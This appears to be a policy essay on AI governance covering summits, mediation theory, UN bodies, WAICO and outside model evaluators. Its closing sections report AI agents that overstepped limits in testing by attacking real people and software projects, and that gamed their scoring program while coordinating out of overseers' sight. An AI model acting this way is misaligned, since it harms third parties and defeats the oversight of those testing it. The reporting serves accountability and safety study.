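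France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain had hosted an earlier summit, so its refusal shows that former hosts do not always support a later host's text.

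India brought the United States and China back to a shared summit declaration in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the New Delhi declaration, which observers had expected on a Friday, came out late on Saturday with both countries' endorsement. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations signed it. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) adds that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. The Week (2026) put the number of participating countries at about 118, so roughly a quarter had not endorsed the text.

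The declaration contained no concrete commitments. The signatories promised to respect national sovereignty, and the attached initiatives were voluntary. One of them, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. It may help a ministry that has no testing staff, but neither power has to use it or publish the results.

Both powers signed declarations only at Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither text restricted what they could do. The declarations can still be useful, since governments often agree on general language before they agree on duties. But the summits have not moved steadily toward duties. Between 2023 and 2026, the texts grew broader while AI systems became much more capable.

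Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Announcing it, President Guy Parmelin called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The government's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and its safe and responsible use. It also wants "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such processes could be more useful than another declaration, because each summit has had a new organiser. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

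According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, the summit is expected to cost about six million Swiss francs, and sponsors may not exert undue influence. Switzerland's delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, ran CERN, the European physics laboratory, until 2025 and has long experience of getting scientists from rival states to work together. Persuading governments to limit their own companies is a different task, and the published plans give her no leverage for it.

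### Unofficial talks between experts

Scientists and former officials can meet when governments will not, and can discuss ideas without committing anyone to them. The best-known series of such meetings on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought senior Western and Chinese researchers together since October 2023. Participants have included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

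The scientists could agree on this partly because they did not have to implement it. A government that adopted the first red line would have to decide what counts as self-improvement when developers already use AI to write much of their code. It would then have to find out whether companies on the other side were complying.

Unofficial talks can still prepare the way for official ones. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, cites the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of the Oslo negotiations, in which unofficial contacts gradually gave Israelis and Palestinians "a degree of working trust". Each side came to think the other had its own reasons for wanting a settlement. American and Chinese researchers could do something similar by telling their own governments what worries their counterparts. Officials in Washington will probably listen more readily to an American scientist who has spent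 three days with Chinese colleagues than to a foreign host with the same message.

### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains this difference with a mathematical model of mediation. He argues that neutrality is a handicap in one common task for mediators, persuading a party that its opponent will not back down.

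Kydd's first example is the 1982 Falklands crisis. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed them because Russia favoured Serbia and would not have urged a needless concession. He notes that Stigler disputes this, arguing that Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and that the invasion threat was unimportant.

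In the model, one party makes an offer without knowing how willing the other is to fight. The mediator has some information about this, which may be wrong, and can say anything without penalty. Because a larger concession always makes conflict less likely, a mediator who cares only about avoiding conflict has a reason to say the opponent is determined, whatever it believes. The party making the offer knows this and ignores the advice.

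### A worked example

A simpler version with invented numbers shows the stakes. State A wants a strict rule, such as the right to send inspectors into the other side's laboratories. It gains 10 if the other side accepts and loses 4 if the talks collapse. It can instead concede and settle for an exchange of written reports, worth 4. There is a one-in-three chance that the other side is "resolved" and would refuse inspectors.

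| State A's choice | Opponent is resolved (probability 1/3) | Opponent is not resolved (probability 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the strict demand | −4 (talks collapse) | 10 |
| Concede | 4 | 4 |

Without advice, A expects an average of (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × −4) = 5.33 from demanding and 4 from conceding. A therefore makes the demand, and the talks have a one-in-three chance of collapsing.

Now a mediator offers to tell A whether the opponent is resolved. It has studied the opponent carefully but could be mistaken. If it only wants to avoid collapse, it will always say "resolved", because the talks are safe if A believes it and concedes, whereas saying "not resolved" would lead to a collapse whenever the mediator had misjudged. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from the mediator and makes its demand as before, which leaves the risk of collapse unchanged.

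By contrast, a mediator who shares A's interests tells A when it thinks the opponent will give way, because it wants A to get 10. It says "resolved" only when it thinks A would otherwise lose 4, so A can act on either message. If the mediator is always right, A expects (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 4) = 8, and the talks never collapse. If it is wrong one time in ten, A still expects 7.33, and the risk of collapse is one in thirty. A would do better to ignore the advice only if the mediator were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

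The opponent doesn't lose from this arrangement. An opponent that is not resolved would have faced the strict demand anyway, and a resolved one gets a concession where the talks would have failed. This gives Beijing a good reason to tolerate a mediator friendly to Washington. But it holds only if A thinks the chance of a resolved opponent is no higher than three in seven. Above that, A would concede without advice, and an honest mediator would leave a bluffing opponent worse off by telling A the truth.

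A mediator can also be too sympathetic. One that wanted inspectors whatever the consequences would always say "not resolved", so A would have to ignore it too. Kydd finds that the mediator must favour the party it is advising, within limits.

### Evidence and objections

The model implies that a biased mediator succeeds by getting concessions from its own friend. Kydd cites a study by Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which states that had challenged another state did worse when they were allied with the mediator. But many of those mediators were great powers that could have used rewards and threats on their allies, so the allies may have conceded for that reason rather than because they believed what the mediator told them.

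Other researchers have found ways for a neutral mediator to be credible. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, accept that bias helps but argue that democratic mediators also have more to lose from deception, because a free press is more likely to expose it. That would favour Switzerland, India or South Korea over a government that controls its newspapers. The argument is weaker when the mediator gives its advice in secret and nobody can later establish what it knew. In Rauchhaus's model, a neutral mediator can also be believed, but it prefers a compromise between the two sides' positions, while Kydd's neutral mediator has no preference about the terms. A host that wants a moderate rule may therefore be more credible than one that would accept any text.

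### Trust is a different problem

Two governments may both want a rule but fail to agree on it because each expects the other to cheat. Kydd's *The Honest Broker*, the working paper behind his 2006 article, examines this problem and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about bias.

In this model, each side can cooperate or defect. Both gain if both cooperate, and neither gains if both defect. A trustworthy side prefers to cooperate if the other does too, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit its partner. The mediator knows something about each side's past conduct and decides whether to vouch for that side.

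Suppose the United States and China are considering a mutual limit on a dangerous kind of training, and the mediator thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that China will comply. If the mediator vouches for China, the United States will comply too. If it warns the United States, both countries will continue the training. Suppose also that the mediator values a successful limit at 1, continued training by both at 0, and a limit that only the United States observes at v. Vouching is then worth (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × v), which is negative only if v is below −0.25. The mediator will therefore warn honestly only if it considers one-sided cheating more than a quarter as bad as a successful limit is good. A mediator that merely wants an agreement will vouch for a government that will probably cheat, so neither government should rely on it.

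A mediator biased towards China or the United States would vouch for that country too readily. Each government needs an assurance about the other, so the one the mediator doesn't favour would have little reason to believe it. Kydd finds that in a single round, a mediator is credible only if it prefers no cooperation to seeing either side exploited. When the parties expect to need the same mediator again, its reputation can make up for a small bias.

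### What this implies for neutral and allied hosts

A summit host is in much the same position as the mediator who only wants to avoid collapse, because people will judge its success partly by how many of the leaders it invited sign. If the Swiss hosts told American officials that China would walk out over a particular clause, the officials would have to ask whether the hosts simply wanted the clause gone. A host might remedy this by deciding in advance which weak texts it would refuse to publish, and saying so. Ending a summit without a declaration would embarrass the host, but it would also make the next warning easier to believe.

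Neutral hosts can do other jobs that depend less on being believed. Kydd models only one of a mediator's jobs and does not claim that it matters most. A government can judge a proposed definition of an "incident" on its merits whoever wrote it, so Singapore could usefully draft one for the bilateral channel. Neutral states also have an advantage in vouching for compliance, if they are willing to report a violation by either power. Changing the host every year or two weakens that advantage, because each government hosts once and has little reputation as a host to protect. A permanent secretariat or a long-term Swiss role would help more than a larger conference.

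An allied host is more useful for advising its own ally in private. South Korea or Britain could tell Washington that Beijing will never accept foreign inspectors but would exchange test results, and Washington would have some reason to listen. Neither could persuade Beijing that the Americans would not change their position. Beijing would need to hear that from a state that shares more of its interests, so a dispute in which both sides misjudge each other may need two go-betweens.

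Suitable states are scarce, because the adviser has to favour one side and know the other well. Those who know a government best have often come to sympathise with it, as Haig had with Britain. South Korea's companies know a lot about Chinese demand for memory chips, but Seoul can't infer from that what China's leaders would accept in a laboratory. Kydd mentions one exception, a mediator that agrees with one side on one issue and with the other on another. India might qualify if it shared China's interest in open models and America's in protecting networks from attack. It could then tell Beijing when Washington was serious about restricting model weights, and tell Washington when Beijing was serious about resisting inspections, and each would have reason to believe it.

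## The United Nations bodies and the China-led world AI organisation

Summit hosts change every year or two, so each has little time to earn the trust of the US and Chinese governments. A permanent organisation could do better, and two efforts to build one are under way. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. None of these bodies can make a developer test, change or withhold a model. Their supporters hope that advising governments and bringing them together will eventually lead to common rules.

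### What the UN has built

The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote. It can recommend rules to governments but cannot bind them, except on matters such as the UN's own budget. In September 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. Academics had proposed more ambitious bodies, some modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chesterman, who had been the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that governments at that year's summit had neither the will nor the money for such bodies.

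A resolution of August 2025 set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and present a summary report each year to the Dialogue, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The report should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so neither can consider military questions such as whether a human should approve each drone strike.

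The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Under its terms, the two chairs write a summary, and governments do not sign a declaration. This prevents a government from holding up the meeting over a passage it dislikes, but it also means that no government has accepted the passage. If a Kenyan minister argued that the US–China incident channel should also warn third countries, the chairs could record the argument, and Washington and Beijing could ignore it. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and adds that nobody there is discussing a treaty (Magliveras, 2026).

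The panel is an auxiliary because it supplies facts to decision-makers. The Dialogue is also an auxiliary for now, because it supplies a venue. Its chairs could become mediators, since they are due to consult governments on common priorities before the UN reviews the Compact. To mediate on frontier systems, they would need proposals that the two home states were willing to discuss.

Companies and campaigners take part in many of these forums, but Natorski (2025) concludes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still decide the agenda, the text and how to carry it out. He bases this on documents and his own attendance at UN and other meetings up to mid-2025. The resulting commitments are "soft law", which is not binding. Chesterman adds that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build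 and when to release it. Most of the governments that control the UN's texts have no control over those companies.

### The vote on the panel

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General proposed forty members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and most of America's allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate.

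No more than two members may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the forty seats between them. This suits a panel meant to speak to the whole world, but it limits the panel's first-hand knowledge of frontier systems, which is the hardest kind to get elsewhere. Most of the people who have worked directly on those systems live in the two countries.

The vote showed that the United States could not block the panel's creation. But the panel has no power to demand information, so it must rely on published research and whatever companies choose to share. When the AI Office in Brussels found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, it could insist on more. A UN panel in the same position could only report that the evidence was missing. This would still be worth doing, since governments without testing staff often cannot tell a well-supported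 safety claim from a poor one.

### A second scientific report

Governments already had an international review of the science in the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the UN panel, the report summarises evidence without recommending rules, and the two differ mainly in who backs them.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
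|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | The British government, following the Bletchley summit | The General Assembly |
| Who writes it | More than a hundred experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio | Forty members with three-year terms |
| How states can influence it | They nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the text | They vote on the list of members |

Neither arrangement requires governments to approve the text line by line, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers. That procedure is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it awkward for governments to disown what they approved. Without it, the AI reports can be franker and come out faster. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025 because the field had changed too much to wait for the next edition. But a minister who dislikes a finding can say that no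 government agreed to it.

The British-backed report started more than two years before the UN panel and has staff at the UK's AI institute, which tests frontier models. However, it depends on British funding, which a change of government in London could end, and officials in countries such as Zambia may reasonably question why a global review should rely on one rich country's budget. The UN panel addresses that concern more than it fills a scientific gap, because both groups review much of the same literature. They would duplicate less work if the panel started from the existing report and focused on effects in countries that receive little research attention, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Bengali.

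### Has scientific advice changed a binding rule?

No international report on AI has yet clearly led to a binding rule on frontier developers. The nearest European example is the Code of Practice, which drew on some of the same knowledge through Bengio, who chaired one of the expert groups that drafted it. But the Code binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU AI Act behind it was already law.

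California offers a better case. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, an incident reporting system and whistleblower protections. That September Newsom signed a law containing versions of all three. The state already had authority over the largest American developers, and a legislator had a bill ready to amend, so the advisers did not have to persuade anyone to create the power to act.

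The UN panel writes for 193 governments, most of which have no such bill or authority. Better science may not change that. Scientists disagree about AI, and Chesterman points to climate change as a case where they broadly agree about the problem and governments still find it hard to act.

The panel could be more useful if it worked on questions that somebody is about to decide. For example, the United States and China still have to decide whether to use their incident channel for any break-in by an AI agent or only for serious harm. The panel could go through the known incidents of 2026 and work out how many warnings each threshold would have produced, and how long before the damage they would have come, without recommending either threshold. Officials on both sides could check the results.

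### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN organ that can impose duties on every member state. When it finds a threat to international peace, it can adopt binding measures if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each can block a Council rule on its own AI developers.

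In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on the risks of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already addressed its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Altman and Amodei had an auxiliary role. They knew more than anyone else present about what their systems could do, including the agents that had escaped that summer, but they were also describing products they sell, and the Council has no technical staff of its own to test what they said.

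A briefing binds nobody, but the Security Council can also impose requirements on every state, as it did in 2004 when resolution 1540 required them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. A similar resolution could serve Scott Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from such groups. If Washington and Beijing agreed on it, the Council could require all 193 UN members to stop the publication of certain model weights, even where local universities and businesses depend on them. Without a veto, the resolution would fail only if at least seven of the Council's fifteen members did not vote for it.

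This is awkward for those who want the UN to protect smaller countries. Those countries have the votes in the General Assembly but cannot use them to bind the home states, which can bind smaller countries through the Security Council.

### The agreement signed in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. No country formally announced its membership until the signing on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is therefore separate from the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

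The signed agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved the first on 6 November, according to the text of its decision. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that 38 countries had become founding members and that China would press ahead with making the organisation operational. The organisation will not legally exist until two more of those countries ratify the agreement.

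SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 signatories: sixteen in Asia, a group in which it includes Russia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa signed at the ceremony. Iran, Vietnam and Togo were among those that followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The 37 have roughly two-fifths of the world's population, less than the nearly half that a Chinese science exchange centre estimates. China alone accounts for more than a third of their combined population.

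No G7 country or EU member is on the list. India, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, the states best placed to carry proposals between Washington and Beijing, are also absent. WAICO therefore brings China together with countries that mostly build no frontier systems, but not with the United States, the other home state.

### How WAICO would decide

The organisation has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat to carry out its decisions. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. They are supposed to decide by consensus and, if every effort to reach it fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

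With 38 members, WAICO would need 26 for a quorum. If all 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision, which is fewer than half of the membership. With only the first three members, the quorum would be two. Magliveras calculates that one vote could then settle a matter, but two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two, so a single member could decide only if the other abstained. He is right to worry more broadly that if few countries ratify, WAICO will be an agreement between China and one or two partners, despite its global name.

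China has one vote, like every other member, and no veto on this description of the rules. Its influence would come from having proposed the organisation, providing its headquarters, and having the companies with the most to offer other members. The agreement bases members' fees on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and allows adjustments for a country's wealth. WAICO can also take money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. That condition will need careful enforcement if a developer pays for a project that recommends the developer's own model.

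### What members hope to get

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, create a fair environment for international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and deal jointly with AI's risks. Like the UN bodies, WAICO leaves out military uses. The functions Magliveras lists include training, shared research, open-source development, the coordination of technical standards and a platform to match supply with demand.

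If Zambia's health ministry needed a system to help nurses in rural clinics read X-rays, it might use the platform to find a Chinese developer with a suitable model, a Malaysian company to host it and money to train staff. This could be more useful to the ministry than a seat at a dialogue in Geneva. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, thinks this promise of capabilities is WAICO's main attraction. It adds that abrupt changes in American policy, including the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, may make China look like the steadier partner.

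Such help can also shape rules. Once the clinics have bought the system, the ministry has a reason to adopt the technical standards the system already meets. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards. Some members have not committed to a single approach. Kenya and Brazil both joined while considering bills that resemble the EU's AI Act.

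None of the listed functions lets WAICO test a frontier system or stop a release. Magliveras thinks it could produce binding principles without a further treaty, but no such principles exist. If its members wanted to restrict DeepSeek, they would still depend on the Chinese government to enforce the restriction. China is a principal over its own developers regardless of WAICO. For now, WAICO is best described as an auxiliary in preparation that aims to write standards.

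### WAICO and the UN

According to SESEC, supporting the UN is one of WAICO's three work priorities. The organisation's founding agreement also tasks it with promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi launched in 2023. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

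The second remark is an argument for universal membership, which the UN has and WAICO does not. But Guterres's presence gave the new organisation some of the UN's standing before it had done anything. Magliveras asks how the Global Dialogue could leave WAICO out if WAICO produced actual rules, since the UN has none of its own.

In CEIAS's view, WAICO may help China more by building a standing group of countries that support Chinese positions at the UN than by writing principles. The 38 founding members have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. This is well short of a majority, but governments that meet regularly in Shanghai could arrive in New York with an agreed text before others have settled their positions. This kind of influence is legitimate, and Western governments have long prepared positions in the G7, but it means that supporting the UN can also be a way of steering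 it.

WAICO could not mediate between Washington and Beijing, because American officials would see it as serving China. But some of its members might be able to advise Beijing privately. Kydd's model suggests that Beijing will believe unwelcome advice more readily from a government that shares its interests. Indonesia or Brazil could tell Chinese officials that other countries would not trust Chinese models without independent tests. Their membership in WAICO would make the message harder to dismiss as American pressure.

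### Washington's objection and the G20

In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. The Trump administration reversed course. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" and, according to VOA, called AI "almost completely good". He conceded that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", but promised that the United States would not permit rules that destroyed its potential.

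The slogan reflects a serious concern that, in a body with one vote per country, governments that build no frontier systems could restrict those that do while losing little themselves. Some of these governments censor their own citizens and might want AI rules that help them do it. But this concern applies to a regulator, and the UN panel is not allowed even to recommend policy. Washington therefore had to base its vote against the panel on what it might become. The June order on Anthropic's models also showed how far a single government can regulate the rest of the world without consulting it.

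The United States prefers to promote its own AI principles through the G20, a group of large economies that it chairs in 2026. The forum has practical advantages for the United States. The G20 works by consensus, so other members cannot outvote the United States. The group has no permanent staff who might turn principles into a programme, and the host has much control over the agenda and the guest list. In November 2025 Trump announced that South Africa, a full member, would not be invited to the Miami summit.

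Both home states, the United States and China, belong to the G20, so a text adopted there, unlike a General Assembly resolution, would need the consent of both. It would still be voluntary. In 2019 the G20 endorsed AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the two governments have continued to disagree widely since then.

American policy could also change from within. VOA reports that after the November elections, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Few of her colleagues have called for as much, and a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

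### The case for a body that includes everyone

In 2024 the UN's advisory body counted which countries had joined the seven most important international initiatives on AI. Chesterman reports that only the seven members of the G7 were in all of them, while a hundred or more states were in none. Only G7 members could have been in all seven, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7's own ministers. The number in none is more significant, since it is more than half of the world's governments.

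The absence of governments that only buy access to frontier systems affects what the rules cover. Governments that train these systems tend to ask how to prevent a catastrophe without slowing their companies down. Those that only buy access may care more about whether they can keep it, or who pays when an AI agent damages a hospital's records. The New Delhi declaration, with many more countries taking part, gave much more space to such concerns than the Bletchley declaration did.

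Representation alone does not settle who should decide. Equal votes give a country of 70,000 people the same weight as one of more than a billion, and some of the Assembly's delegates represent unelected governments. The strength of a country's claim to a vote also depends on what the rule does. Countries can fairly claim a vote on a permanent ban on publishing model weights, which would affect them all for years, but they have a weaker claim to vote on whether one company should patch a flaw this week.

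Smaller groups can sometimes produce law where the UN has not. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, although Magliveras wrote that August that nobody had. Canada, Israel and Japan have also signed it. The convention does not fill the gap the UN has left, because it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but gives no one the power to inspect a frontier developer.

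### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House argued in 2026 that serious coordination on AI cannot happen until a crisis crosses borders. Chesterman makes a similar case from history. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency because of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He argues that the reasons "we" need global governance do not explain why those with power would create it.

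This prediction casts doubt on the hope that the panel and the Dialogue will grow into a regulator through patient work. It does not refute the argument for including everyone, because it is about what governments will do. The prediction is hard to test. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, Brussels, Washington and Beijing each responded using powers or contacts they already had, but someone who holds the crisis theory can always say that the damage was too small.

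Chesterman himself cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as an exception. It limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed on it quickly without a disaster on the scale of a war. A few companies made most of those chemicals and could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but there is no harmless substitute for the product they are racing to build.

A crisis might also produce the wrong institution. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The Council's fifteen members wrote rules for the whole world with almost no debate. They could act so fast partly because they could borrow from a 1999 UN convention that few states had ratified but many had helped to negotiate.

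The slower bodies can do useful work before an emergency. Governments in the Global Dialogue could agree on a draft definition of a serious AI incident, a list of who must be warned and a time limit for emergency restrictions. The United States would probably refuse to endorse the draft now, but diplomats in New York could use it after an attack, when they would need a text the same day and have no time to consult countries such as Kenya or Indonesia.

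## Outside evaluators: the UK institute and independent testers

Unlike the UN's scientific panel, which has to rely on what others publish or volunteer, evaluators can test the models directly. They act as auxiliaries, supplying evidence while others decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw the system. But they mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, and the events of 2026 tested how far they can rely on that agreement.

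### How a British institute tests American models

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and has no authority over companies in California. Its access began at the Bletchley summit in 2023, where leading developers made a political promise to let governments test their models before release. The institute has since worked with them on a voluntary basis. The companies probably value a skilled second opinion and some credibility with other governments.

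The UK AI Security Institute gets more access than a paying customer. As a "trusted testing partner", it can disable the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). A test with the filters on partly measures the filters, so disabling them lets the institute measure what the model would do for someone who had got past them.

The UK institute publishes results under the models' names. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level cybersecurity tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent. A ministry with no testing staff can use such figures without relying on either company's account of its own product.

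A bad test result has no automatic consequence. The institute can report it to the developer, brief British ministers and publish its findings, but no British law lets the institute delay a release. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies without enforcement authority in other middle powers too.

### When the institute's own test went wrong

In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later found that in 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence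 of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The test conditions also contributed. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Some instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The institute is unsure whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

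Those targets had not agreed to take part in a safety test. Some were users of GitHub, an American platform for sharing code, so a British government exercise had reached into a private American service without permission. The institute notified GitHub and the other affected parties, published an account of its mistakes, and began adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It also intends to have METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, review the incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

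### The findings on GPT-6 Astra

The institute tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, again with the filters off but this time entirely in simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the exercise.

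OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI simulated its own everyday coding work while the institute set a difficult hacking exercise with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's figure would matter more to a buyer choosing an office assistant, and the institute's to a government worried about how an agent behaves under pressure.

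In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the unfavourable independent findings. OpenAI did describe independent evaluations of this kind in the system card, the long technical document that developers publish with a model. Irregular, another private tester, wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk" to real-world systems, although its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. None of the testers could have stopped the release, so OpenAI had to decide what to do about these results.

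### Six days inside OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two sides agreed terms on 29 July, and the researchers published their report on 26 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

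OpenAI gave the outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which was never meant for release, and they had to request data because they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and the four extra days led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

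Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though it agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. The researchers stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope was a greater restriction. It covered seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate.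 As a result, the public learned a great deal about the agents but much less about OpenAI's responsibility for them.

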